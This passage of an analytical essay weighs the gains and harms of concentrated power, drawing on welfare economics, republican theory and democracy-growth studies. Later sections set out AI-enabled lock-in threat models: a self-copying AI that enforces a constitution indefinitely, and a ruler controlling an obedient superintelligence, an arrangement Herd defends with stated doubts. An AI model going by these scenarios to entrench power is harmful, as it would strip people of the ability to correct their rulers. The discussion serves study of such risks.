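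The economist Amartya Sen objected that counting all satisfaction ignores where it comes from. In his example, a government can help a poor person at a rich person's expense either by redistributing some of the rich person's money or by letting the poor person, a sadist, torture the rich one. If each person would be as satisfied under one policy as under the other, someone who counts only satisfaction has to call the two policies equally good.

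The philosopher R. M. Hare answered that such cases are unrealistic, because no real sadist or Nazi wants anything intensely enough to outweigh what the victims suffer. But Chang points out that the desires need not be intense if enough people share them. If 1,000 people each gain 1 from dominating a minority of ten, and each of the ten loses 50, the gains total 1,000 and the losses 500. Hare is probably right that a single tyrant's enjoyment will rarely outweigh the suffering of a whole country, but his answer is much weaker when many people dominate a small minority.

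### Excluding preferences for ruling others

Harsanyi did not count "clearly antisocial preferences", such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when the people who held them were well informed and thinking clearly. He argued that our obligations to other people rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt someone else out of malice. The economist George Stigler, quoted by Chang, similarly suggested that an offender's gain from a crime need not count as a gain to society.

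Harsanyi's list does not include the desire for power, and a general can want to rule without wishing anyone ill. Harsanyi's exclusions would therefore remove only the part of the controller's gain of 200 that came from malice. They could also reduce the losses counted for the other 99 people. If half of each person's loss was envy of the controller, their combined loss would count as only 99, and the total would rise from −98 to +1 even with the controller's gain left out.

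The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion. BLTC Research's *Preference* explains that he distinguished personal preferences, about what we ourselves do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get, and would count only the personal ones. This exclusion seems to closely fit the desire for power over others, since anyone who wants such power wants to decide what other people do or get.

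In Dworkin's example, a white applicant supports a law school's exclusion of black students. His preference is personal if he supports it because it improves his own chances of admission, and external if he supports it out of contempt for black people. Dworkin argued that if external preferences count, people's prospects depend on how much others respect or like them, so the calculation no longer treats everyone as an equal. H. L. A. Hart, also a legal philosopher, replied that ignoring someone's external preferences is a form of "undercounting" that denies that person equal concern.

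Chang thinks Dworkin's argument assumes what it needs to prove, but he keeps the distinction for a different reason. If the point of adding up preferences is to show equal concern for everyone, it makes little sense to give weight to a preference that rests on unequal concern. This is a better argument, but it will not persuade someone who adds up preferences simply to satisfy as many as possible.

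Applied to rulers, Dworkin's rule oddly gives more weight to the gains of one who wants palaces than to the gains of one who cares how his subjects live. Suppose 150 of the controller's 200 is tax revenue he will spend on himself, and the other 50 is his pleasure in deciding how people live. The 150 satisfies a personal preference, so the rule excludes only the 50, and the total is 100 + 150 − 198 = +52.

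The boundary between personal and external preferences is also uncertain. Chang notes that if "good" is defined broadly enough, any external preference becomes a personal one, and power could then be a good that the controller wants for himself. Some students paid Pikulina and Tergiman for the right to set a partner's payment, but not for any particular payment. Their preference is hard to classify because what they wanted for themselves was to decide what another person got.

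Chang argues for leaving these preferences out completely rather than giving them a reduced weight. If we counted them at a tenth of their strength, the gain to a controller who valued his power at more than 1,980 would still outweigh everyone else's combined loss of 198.

*Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 2010) compares two ways to stop objectionable preferences from deciding policy. Rights usually filter the output by forbidding certain decisions, however many people want them. A filter on the input refuses to count certain preferences at all. Goodin thinks rights alone are not enough, because a state disrespects its citizens merely by weighing other people's wish to degrade them.

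To justify excluding such preferences, he looks for reasons that the people who hold them could accept. One is mutual forbearance, in which each person gives up meddlesome preferences provided everyone else does the same. This could persuade people who expect to be ruled, or who do not know whether they will be, but not someone who already controls the technology.

Goodin also draws on Hegel's paradox of the master and the slave, in which a master who wants recognition gets little satisfaction from someone he treats as a thing. Goodin infers that even a sadist's preferences imply a wish for public policy to respect his victims' dignity. This argument works less well for a ruler who wants obedience rather than recognition, because he may be content with subjects whose dignity no law protects.

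### Cancelling the gain against the losses

If a thief steals $100, he gains what his victim loses, and economists who add up costs and benefits usually leave such transfers out. Power over others looks similar, because nobody can rule unless somebody else is ruled. In *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development*, Pagano uses the example of Robinson Crusoe, who can have food and shelter alone on his island but can have power over someone only once Friday arrives. Pagano describes Friday as consuming a negative amount of power.

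The transfer rule is attractive because it does not require anyone to judge the controller's motives or compare his feelings with other people's. But the power gained and the power lost may differ in value even if they are equal in amount. If each of the 99 people lost 5 instead of 2 from being controlled, their total loss would be 495 and the full count would fall to 100 + 200 − 495 = −195. The transfer rule would still give +100, because its result does not depend on how severe the control is.

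Pagano himself subtracts the loss to the people subject to power from its value to the holder, then compares the difference with the cost of producing the power. In the original example the difference is 200 − 198 = 2, so producing the power would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 2.

He adds that people tend to produce too much power, because no market makes its holder bargain with everyone who will be subject to it. If the controller had to buy the consent of all 99 people at 2 each, he would pay 198 and still be 2 better off. If each demanded 5, he would do without the control. The argument for counting his 200 is therefore much stronger when he compensates the others. The total is still +102, but nobody is worse off.

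### Whether a society can create more power

The transfer rule is most plausible if the amount of power in a society is fixed. Read (2012), in *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?*, finds this assumption in ancient China and Java as well as in Western thought. Read quotes the international relations scholar Robert Gilpin, who argued that two states can both become richer, but that one can gain power only if the other loses it.

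The American sociologist Talcott Parsons disagreed. The encyclopedia entry *collective and distributive power* explains his distinction between the power of A over B and the power of A and B together. Two villages that could not build a dam alone might be able to build one together, without either losing power.

Parsons compared power with money. Banks can expand the supply of money by lending, as long as people trust them. He thought leaders could similarly expand a society's power if people trusted them enough to commit labour and resources to projects that would produce results only later. If that trust collapsed, much of the power would disappear, as credit does in a bank run.

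Chazel (1964), in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*, objected that Parsons made power legitimate by definition, whereas real power rests on force and exists before any law recognises it. Power also differs from money, a means of exchange, because it creates a hierarchy between people. *`Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968) adds that Parsons was as partisan as the theorists he criticised, because he mostly dismissed the disagreements between them as unimportant. Parsons seems right that cooperation can create power. But once the villages have built their dam, someone has to decide when to open the gates, and a drought may give the villages opposite interests.

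Read thinks the word "power" should cover cooperation as well as conflict, and that we should not separate the two. In an election, one party's gain in seats is another's loss. But the losers accept the result only because the rules protect their chance of winning later, and both parties have to maintain those rules. Read regards maintaining the rules together as an exercise of power too.

### What can grow for everyone and what cannot

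Much of the dispute disappears once we specify which kind of power we mean. *Scarcity, Conflict, Desire* (1988) argues that everyone's power can increase at once if power primarily means the capacity to carry out one's intentions, or power to act. For example, if three farmers can each irrigate 10 fields and a new pump raises this to 20, 20 and 60, all three gain power to act. But one farmer's share of the total rises from a third to 60 per cent, and the other two shares must fall because shares always add up to 100 per cent.

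Even the total amount of power over others is not completely fixed. When two self-sufficient neighbours begin to specialise and trade, each comes to depend on the other, so in Emerson's terms each gains power over the other. Only the difference between them has to balance, so if one neighbour has an advantage of 5, the other has a disadvantage of 5. Chambers (2006) also argues in *Transforming Power* that people with power over others can use it to increase those people's power to act.

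The supply of high office is closer to fixed. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in 1976, and his examples included leadership jobs and Old Master paintings. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) interprets Hirsch as meaning scarce goods whose supply can increase little or not at all without a loss of quality. A parliament of 100 members, for example, can add ten seats without removing anyone, but this would reduce the quality of every seat, because each member's share of the votes would fall from 1 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

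Read points out that two people can both enjoy superior status if each privately considers himself the better of the two. They cannot both have superior control over the dam, because if they disagree about whether to open it, they cannot both get their way.

A technology that increases everyone's power to act can benefit everyone, and that increase should be counted among its other benefits. A larger share of power cannot benefit everyone, because someone else's share has to shrink.

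### Counting power and then its results

People often value power for what it will bring, as Hobbes's definition implies, so it is easy to count the same benefit twice. An orchard may be worth $1,000 because its future harvests are worth $1,000 today, but its owner does not have $2,000 in benefits.

The controller's 200 can be divided in the same way:

value of power = value of expected results + value of deciding.

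If he expects 150 in tax revenue and values deciding at 50, we can count either the 200 or its two parts. If we count the 200 and then add the 150 when the taxes arrive, the total rises from +102 to +252 only because we have counted the 150 twice. We could also double-count the losses, if the 2 that each of the 99 people loses already includes the taxes they expect to pay.

A power that nobody uses can still have value. A town may be glad to have an emergency pump even in a year without floods. We can value such a power in advance, by multiplying each possible result by its probability, or afterward, by counting what happened. Adding the two figures would count the same results twice.

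Counting the value of deciding separately is legitimate as long as it really is separate. Harsanyi argued that free choice has a value of its own, because people would not want moral rules to govern every minute of their lives. On his view, a person may choose the worse of two outcomes if

value of the worse outcome + value of free choice ≥ value of the better outcome.

If an evening of volunteering would do 8 units of good and an evening with a novel would do 5, the novel is permissible when free choice is worth at least 3. But Harsanyi was writing about people's choices in their own lives. If the controller's freedom to decide counts, so should the freedom of the 99 people he decides for. If each of them valued that freedom at 1, and the original losses did not already include it, their losses would rise by 99, almost twice what the controller gains from deciding.

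Dworkin also used the phrase "double counting", but he meant that external preferences give some people extra influence over what happens to others, not that anyone had counted both a benefit and its results.

### The cost of competing for power

The totals so far assume that the controller used no resources to gain his power. In 1967 the economist Gordon Tullock pointed out that even a pure transfer can use up a lot of resources if people compete for it. A theft only moves money from one person to another, but thieves put time and effort into stealing, and owners spend money on locks. Economists call it rent-seeking when people use resources to capture wealth or privileges instead of producing something.

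Tullock later modelled such contests as lotteries in which each contestant's chance of winning equals his share of the total spending. If n equal contestants compete for a stake S, each keeps spending until another unit would raise his expected winnings by only one unit. Together they spend

S × (n − 1)/n.

Suppose everyone competing for the control values it at 200. The stake is 202, because the winner gains 200 and also avoids losing 2. Two contestants spend 101 between them, which reduces the full count from +102 to +1 and the transfer rule's total from +100 to −1. Ten contestants spend about 182 in total, which reduces the full count to about −80. This spending counts as a loss whatever we think of the desire to rule, because it uses labour and materials that people could have used for something else.

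Not all of the spending is waste. A bribe is a transfer, so the model overstates the loss if contestants mainly bribe officials, although people may then compete to become those officials. Contests can also have useful by-products. Pagano argues that agrarian societies, which fixed power by birth, gave people little reason to innovate, whereas industrial societies let people gain power by accumulating wealth and education. He also thinks this competition can go too far, with people accumulating wealth mainly to keep ahead of one another.

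*Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) predicts that positional contests will become more prominent as societies grow richer and meet basic needs. If so, a technology that makes everyone richer could also lead people to spend more on competing for power. Hirsch described something similar with leadership jobs. As more people compete for them, applicants need longer educations than earlier applicants did to get the same jobs.

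Making one person's control permanent would stop the contests, but it might not save much. If two people competed every year for control worth 202 a year, they would spend a total of 1,010 over ten contests. A single contest for all ten years would have a stake of 2,020, and, ignoring interest, they would also spend 1,010 on it, all at the start.

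## The case that concentrated power harms people

Weighing the gains and losses from power requires counting what people lose when someone else has power over them. Critics of concentrated power describe four losses: people live at another's mercy, they get worse government, nobody can correct their rulers' mistakes, and fewer ideas about how to live shape the future. Even modest amounts of power can cause the first two, while the last two depend mainly on extreme or permanent power.

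### Living at another's mercy

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave is not free even if his master never beats him, never sells his children and lets him work as he likes, because the master could interfere whenever he chose and nothing except his own will prevents it. Pettit called this domination. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes, the slave would seem as free as his neighbours.

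The argument's premises are that a free person must not depend on someone else's goodwill and that unchecked power makes people depend on it. If both are true, unchecked power harms people even under a ruler who never misuses it.

Other philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that a master's power reduces freedom through what he is likely to do. If a kind master has a 1 per cent chance of turning cruel each year, the chance that he does so within 30 years is

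1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26, or 26 per cent.

A slave who knows his master could turn cruel will probably flatter him and keep quiet about his own opinions, so he loses something even if the cruelty never comes. The two views differ most clearly over a master who is certain to stay kind and does not want flattery. Pettit's view implies that the slave still lacks something, which seems right, since he would have reason to want legal freedom even if it changed nothing in his daily life. But no real ruler is certain to stay kind, so nearly all the same rulers are objectionable on both views.

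Critics also object that every state holds this kind of power. A government that can stop masters from enslaving people needs police, who could enslave people themselves. Pettit answers that a state does not dominate its citizens if they share equally in controlling it. Thomas Simpson, in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), replies that if citizens are strong enough to control a government, a large enough group of them can do what it likes to anyone else. In a village of 100 people that decides by majority vote, any 51 could take a neighbour's house.

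Niko Kolodny's argument in *The Pecking Order* (2023) is less vulnerable to this objection. Kolodny thinks people have a complaint against being another person's inferior, and that unequal power can make them so. The villager who loses her house has suffered a wrong, but she has one vote like everyone else and might belong to the next majority. If one villager commanded the police and answered to nobody, the other 99 would be his inferiors however well he treated them. The contrast is weaker if the same 51 people always vote together, because the other 49 then have equal votes but no influence.

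Kolodny accepts some inequalities of power. A judge has power over a defendant, but only in court and under rules she did not write, and other people can overrule her. A state can therefore hold great power without making anyone inferior, if its officials' power has similar limits and citizens have an equal say in what the state does.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar describes something like the kind master on a national scale. In her example, AI does all the work, the state gives everyone generous handouts, and people vote for whichever candidate offers the most. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. Hadshar thinks this would be much worse than a future with proper representation, even if everyone were materially well off. Someone who cares only about living standards would disagree, and evidence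 about living standards could not resolve that disagreement.

Domination does not require concentration, though. If 100 masters own one slave each, power over the slaves is widely dispersed, but every slave is still at a master's mercy. The argument therefore applies to small workplaces as well as dictatorships. Concentration makes domination worse mainly by removing alternatives. An employee with a bad boss can leave if there are 100 other employers, but not if one company or the state provides all the jobs. Breaking up a large power therefore helps only if the people under it can then escape the smaller ones or hold them to account.

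### Neglect and abuse

Rulers who need nobody's consent can also govern badly. This argument relies on the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that rulers look after people mainly because they need them. Unlike the argument from domination, it can be tested, because if it is right, people will be worse off in ways that researchers can measure.

The worst harms of concentrated power are atrocities. In an 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration, Hadshar gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Democracy usually prevents small groups of extremists from doing this, because a democratic government needs a large part of the population to support its general direction. Hadshar adds that people willing to seize power may well have other bad traits, and that rulers who start with good intentions may abandon them once they are secure.

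Most bad government is not dramatic, so researchers have looked for its effects in ordinary economic figures. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) uses data from 175 countries between 1960 and 2010, in which average income per head was $8,149 in democracies and $2,074 elsewhere. This gap is weak evidence of democracy's effect, since rich and poor countries differ in many other ways.

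Acemoglu and colleagues therefore studied what happened when countries changed. They counted a country as democratic only if several sources agreed that it was, which gave them 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals. Incomes typically fell just before a transition, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mistake an ordinary recovery for an effect of democracy. To avoid this, they modelled a country's income in each year as

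income = effect of democracy + effect of income in the previous four years + country effect + year effect,

with income per head measured in logarithms. The country effect covers lasting differences such as geography, and the year effect covers shocks that hit every country alike.

In their preferred version, democracy raises income by about 0.79 per cent at first. About 96.3 per cent of any gain persists from one year to the next while democracy keeps adding to it, so the eventual gain is

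0.79 / (1 − 0.963) ≈ 21 per cent.

The margin of error runs from about 7 to 35 per cent. Daron Acemoglu told MIT News that democracies are not noticeably richer after five or six years, but are about 20 per cent richer after 25.

The estimate assumes that countries that become democratic were not already on a different path from other countries with similar recent incomes. As a check, Acemoglu and colleagues used democracy's tendency to spread in regional waves, which can reach a country for reasons that have little to do with its own economic prospects. With this method, they estimated a gain of about 25 per cent after 25 years. They also found signs that democracies invest more, provide more schooling and health care, and have less unrest, though they describe this evidence as less clear-cut.

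Other economists have tested how much the result depends on the method and the countries included. *Mastering Panel 'Metrics* (2019) looks at known statistical biases in such models and reports long-run gains of 16 to 26 per cent. In *Revisiting the causal effect of democracy on long-run development*, Eberhardt (2019) found that the main estimate was stable when he removed countries or years. But the estimate from regional waves became statistically insignificant when he left out Turkmenistan, Ukraine and Uzbekistan, which supply less than 1 per cent of the data.

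Eberhardt then let the effect of democracy vary by country and found an average gain of about 12 per cent. *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness* (Eberhardt, 2022) reports an average of 10 per cent, which remains statistically significant.

Pesaran and Smith (2026) raise a more serious challenge in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*. The original model assumes that, apart from democracy and temporary shocks, all countries grow at the same long-run rate. Pesaran and Smith think this is unrealistic because history and institutions leave some countries better placed than others to benefit from new technology. Using 148 of the countries, they first obtained almost the same result as Acemoglu and colleagues. When they let long-run growth rates differ, the estimated gain was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The data therefore cannot rule out that democracy has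 no effect, though this does not show that it has none.

Narita and Sudo (2021), in *The Curse of Democracy*, reach the opposite conclusion for this century. They estimate that a rise in democracy equal to the gap between Mexico and Denmark lowered growth by about 2 percentage points a year between 2001 and 2019. Over that period, growing at 1.9 per cent a year instead of 3.9 would leave a country about 31 per cent poorer.

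That effect is very large, and the method behind it is weaker. Narita and Sudo compare different countries instead of following each country through a change. To separate democracy's effect on growth from other causes, they use five historical influences on democracy, including the death rate among European colonists and the origin of a country's legal system. Each of these could also affect growth directly, and Narita and Sudo accept that none is ideal. They argue that the five are probably not all biased in the same direction. But all five partly reflect how European influence spread, so if poorer countries with less of that influence were catching up for other reasons, the five could share a bias.

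*Does democracy cause growth* (2019), an analysis of earlier studies, attributes their disagreements mainly to the regions and periods they cover. This cannot fully explain the conflict here, because Eberhardt found that the positive result Acemoglu and colleagues reported depends mainly on the years after 2000. Democracy has probably made countries somewhat richer on average, perhaps by 10 per cent over several decades, but this is far less certain than the title of Acemoglu and colleagues' paper suggests.

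These studies also test the effects of concentrated power only indirectly. Many of the new democracies had weak states and a lot of corruption, so a few people may still have held most of the power after the first free election. Every government in the data also needed its people's work, so a ruler whose machines did the work could do much more harm than the studies found.

Such a ruler might still be generous, since generosity would cost little. If AI made an economy 100 times as large and the ruler gave everyone else 1 per cent of it, they would have as much as the whole economy produces today. Hadshar also concedes in her profile that a completely secure ruler would have less reason to censor or torture people, because autocrats do these things partly to stay in power. But a ruler who could easily afford to help might not want to. In the interview, Hadshar points out that rich countries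 already let people in poor countries starve, although preventing it would cost them very little.

The argument from bad government applies whenever concentrated power lets someone do without other people's support. A mayor with a safe seat can neglect a few streets, but atrocities on the scale of Cambodia's require much more power, including control of the people or machines that carry out the killing.

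### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Any ruler makes mistakes, and even a well-meaning one can keep an unjust law because nobody around him sees the injustice. How much harm this does depends partly on how long it lasts. If people have the same chance q of removing a bad ruler or policy each year, it will last on average

1/q years.

An injustice lasts 5 years on average if it has a 20 per cent chance of ending each year, and 50 years if the chance is 2 per cent. As the chance approaches zero, even a small injustice can do more total harm than a short-lived atrocity.

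Rulers have rarely been able to eliminate the chance of losing power. Argentina held elections in 1973, lost its democracy to a coup in 1976 and regained it in 1983. Incomes fall before democratisation, which Acemoglu explains by saying that dictatorships collapse when they have economic problems, so their economic failures have helped to end them.

Hadshar thinks AI could make power much harder to reverse. Strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did all the work and fighting. An AI that ran the government for a dictator could keep following his values after he died, and a regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. These are predictions about technology that does not yet exist.

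In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi explain in more detail how this could happen. They define "lock-in" as a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave, and judge it at least as likely as extinction this century.

One route is an AI system whose task is to enforce a constitution. Human guardians die or change their minds, and their successors may read the constitution differently. An AI could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places, and periodically compare itself with the original to check that its goals had not changed. This could let whoever wrote the constitution govern people born thousands of years later.

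The other route is the settlement of space. The distances between stars are so great that a group holding a star system might be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker, for example by surrounding it with dust clouds or threatening to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If so, the groups that first divided up space could keep their territory, values and governments indefinitely.

Temporary power can become permanent. In Forethought's example, a dictator secures power for 10 years and uses that time to find ways to stay for another 20. If advanced AI arrives within those 20 years, he can use it to stay for good. A coup that looks like a temporary setback might therefore do permanent harm if it happens shortly before such a technology arrives.

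Forethought argues that a global dictatorship need not fade as earlier empires did, because those empires had no AI to preserve them. That argument is reasonable but incomplete, because an AI that kept its goals would still have to apply them to cases that the people who set them had never imagined. An instruction to protect "citizens", for example, might come to mean something quite different once people could copy their minds. A regime could change a great deal in this way, but that would do little to help the people living under it if no one had the power to change it deliberately.

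Permanence is not always harmful. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish its protection of human dignity, and few people think Germans would be better off without that rule. A rule that limits every future government differs from one that keeps a particular person in charge, but whether either does good depends on whether the people who wrote it were right.

Lock-in can also happen without concentrated power. If a thousand groups each held a star system that nobody could conquer, no group would rule the others, but outsiders might never be able to rescue people from a tyrant in one of them. Dispersing power among groups protects people from a single ruler's mistakes only if they can leave their group or change how it is run.

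Forethought uses an imaginary world government to weigh permanent harm against safety. In the example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A world government would remove that risk, but it would permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would lower the value of the future by 5 per cent. If a future without either problem is worth 100, the two choices are worth

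no world government: 0.99 × 100 = 99
world government: 1.00 × 95 = 95.

The world government is the worse choice on these assumed numbers, but it would be the better choice if the risk of extinction were above 5 per cent. The result also depends on how long authoritarian control lasts. If it affected only a tenth of the future's value, the loss would be 0.5 and the world government would score 99.5. Forethought therefore suggests that major international laws could include clauses that require countries to renew them, which would let people undo an arrangement made in an emergency.

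The argument from entrenchment matters most in cases that Stead and Hobbs would call entrenched, and hardly applies to ordinary concentrations of power. A company with 80 per cent of a market may do harm for a decade, but new rivals or a new law can still end its lead.

### Fewer values shaping the future

A permanent ruler might avoid cruelty and still impose a mistaken idea of what is good. Hadshar asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. A Roman emperor who was generous by the standards of his time could still have made slavery permanent.

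The argument from moral diversity starts from the premise that nobody can be sure which values are right. If many people with different values share power, at least one of them is more likely to have a correct view and the means to act on it. They can also argue with one another and try different ways of living, so others may learn from what works. A single ruler can avoid such arguments by surrounding himself with people who agree with him.

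Sharing power also makes bargaining possible. Suppose each powerful person can spend 1 unit on a favourite cause, such as a temple to a particular god, which is worth 1 to that person and nothing to the others. Spending the unit on something everyone values a little, such as preserving wilderness, is worth 0.1 to each of them. A lone ruler will build the temple, since 1 is more than 0.1. If N people agree to spend their units on wilderness together, each gets

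0.1 × N,

which is more than 1 once there are more than ten of them. The bargain shifts spending away from causes that only one person cares about and towards those that many people share. It also requires them to trust one another, because each would do even better by building a temple while the others paid for the wilderness.

Powerful people can have less diverse values than their number suggests. Hadshar expects a small ruling group to have highly correlated backgrounds and views. Suppose 90 of 100 equally powerful people share one set of values and the other ten each have their own. The Herfindahl index of their values is 0.90² + 10 × 0.01² = 0.811, equivalent to about 1.2 equally powerful sets of values.

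Someone might reply that even a single ruler would do a lot of good, because there is a limit to how much he can enjoy spending on himself. Forethought considers a version of this reply in which the benefit of selfish spending diminishes and the benefit of moral spending does not. For example, suppose a ruler's satisfaction is

20√x + 0.1y,

where x is what he spends on himself and y is what he spends on whatever he thinks is good. Another unit spent on himself adds about 10/√x, which falls to 0.1 when x reaches 10,000. If he has a million units, he will therefore spend 99 per cent of them on what he thinks is good.

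But he may be wrong about what is good, and could spend the 990,000 units on temples. Forethought adds that some selfish desires have no natural limit, such as the desire to live as long as possible. A ruler who suspected that moral arguments might change his mind could also make sure he never heard them. According to Hadshar's profile, however, a ruler who cared about finding the right answer might encourage more moral reflection than would otherwise happen, though that reflection would draw on a narrower range of experience.

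Diversity has costs as well. People with different values may fight or fail to cooperate, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who wants to destroy what the others value. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the right values and acts on them, while one in a million would destroy everything if given the power. If N people chosen at random hold power, the chance that at least one has the right values and none is a destroyer is approximately

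(1 − 0.9999ᴺ) × 0.999999ᴺ.

| People who hold power | At least one has the right values | No destroyer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25% | Over 99.9% | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 99% | 63% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 37% | 37% |

With these assumptions, the best number is about 46,000. The figure means little because nobody knows how common either kind of person is. The calculation also assumes that one good person is enough to secure a good future and that nobody can stop a destroyer. If the others could stop a destroyer, a larger number would be better. If the good person controlled only a thousandth of the world's resources, she might achieve much less than the table implies.

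The pattern is more informative than the numbers. Expanding a group of 25 rulers to several thousand people with different values brings a large gain at little risk, while giving everyone on earth the power to destroy everything would be disastrous. But people can share political power without each controlling a dangerous weapon. Billions of voters can influence a government's values while only a few officials have access to its missiles. The risk that someone would destroy everything is therefore a stronger argument for restricting weapons than for restricting votes.

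Like entrenchment, the loss of moral diversity matters mainly when concentration is extreme. If two of ten large companies merge, billions of people still have other ways to act on their values, but if 25 people controlled the future, everyone else's values would have an effect only where those 25 allowed it. The 25 might tolerate thousands of religions and ways of life, but each would survive only as long as they kept tolerating it, just as the slave's comfortable life depends on his master.

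## The case that concentrated power can do good

Someone can accept all these harms and still prefer concentrated power, if dispersed power would be more dangerous or if a ruler with nothing left to fear would treat people well. Russell made both arguments in *Icarus*.

He feared that science would let nations exterminate one another before they found any reason to stop fighting. He hoped that inventions would eventually allow the whole world to be run as one economic unit. Two rival groups would then fight over it, and the winner could impose a single organisation on everyone. He expected this to begin with tyranny and a drastic suppression of liberty. But after half a dozen failed revolts the losers would give up, and the winners, once they felt secure, would "grow less tyrannical and less energetic", and a more thorough democracy might follow.

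Russell ended the book by calling domination of the world by one group, "say the United States", the only solid hope. In the next sentence he doubted even that, because he thought the Roman Empire had been so sterile that the collapse of civilisation might be preferable. He expected secure rulers to relax because they had no rivals, but he also thought that rivalry made energetic people work. A world without it might be peaceful and produce very little that was new.

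### If anyone could destroy a city

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes Russell's fear more precise. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Only nine states have them, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. That record counts against Russell's claim that only domination by one group could save civilisation, but Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the bomb turned out to be hard to make.

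Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of all people, or a loss of more than half of the world's output for over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone opposes. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

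He reaches his conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. Ending all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Delaying the most dangerous inventions is worthwhile, but it does not solve the problem if defences remain much harder to develop than weapons. Secrets leak, or other scientists rediscover them, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die.

Making people less destructive would help surprisingly little. Suppose a disaster might take anywhere from one to 10,000 destructive people, and we think each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of such people prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one, and the chance of that is

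log₁₀(2) / 4 ≈ 0.075, or 7.5 per cent.

Bostrom's own estimate is a reduction in risk of 5 or 10 per cent.

That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be at least 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If each tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99 per cent of them, the world would still lose 80 cities. If a single success could devastate civilisation, stopping 99.99 per cent would still leave a chance of disaster of

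1 − 0.9999⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55, or 55 per cent.

This is why Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of the world's output.

Domestic policing would not stop states from attacking one another, and some states might refuse to monitor their citizens. Bostrom therefore thinks a general solution also needs strong global governance. A single superpower could in theory provide it if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

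Bostrom argues that waiting to build a surveillance system until a black ball is in sight could be too late. The system would take years to build, while the warning might come only days or hours before the first attack. He adds that even a long warning might not be enough, since the Cold War superpowers lived under an obvious threat of annihilation for decades and achieved only limited disarmament.

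The argument is strong if black balls exist. Bostrom leaves that open, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that they don't. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

Even if Bostrom is right, his argument supports only the power to stop acts that a very large majority condemns. It doesn't justify letting a ruler decide what people may believe. But a camera that can record someone assembling a bomb can also record someone printing leaflets. Bostrom accepts that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

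### A ruler with nothing to fear

Bostrom's argument would hold even if rulers were no better than in the past. Seth Herd (2026) argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that a sufficiently secure ruler would probably be better than past ones. He considers a person who controls a superintelligence that obeys faithfully and has no rival.

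Herd's first premise is that most people wish others more good than ill, and that circumstances largely determine whether they act on that goodwill. Past rulers who lost power risked death or torture for themselves and their families, so they had reasons to be ruthless. A ruler with a superintelligence would have no such reasons. Herd therefore thinks that secure power "probably purifies" its holder over decades or centuries. Russell had similar hopes for his victors, though only armies would have protected them.

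His second premise is that past cruelty came mostly from competition, need and ignorance. He argues that Russian nobles exploited their serfs for money, especially when facing ruin, and were rarely sadistic. He says he learned everything he knows about serfdom by asking AI models. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years. A superintelligence could warn a ruler about such promises and make everyone rich at almost no cost to him.

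The third premise is that spreading power widely would be worse. If many people had AI that could invent weapons and build better AI, defenders would have to stop every new kind of attack. If there were 20 kinds, and defenders had a 95 per cent chance of finding an adequate defence against each, their chance of succeeding against all 20 would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Herd adds that the surveillance needed to prevent such attacks would concentrate power anyway.

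He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under a single ruler at 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance of a very bad outcome, under a ruler who is truly sadistic or lacks empathy, at 1 to 10 per cent. He admits these are guesses and calls the matter "far too uncertain to bet the future on". He would rather slow or pause AI development.

Even if we accept his estimates, his conclusion depends on how bad the very bad outcome is. Let a good future be worth 100, the end of civilisation 0, and a permanent sadistic tyranny −V. If the chance of tyranny is 5 per cent and the future is otherwise good, a single ruler is worth

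0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × V.

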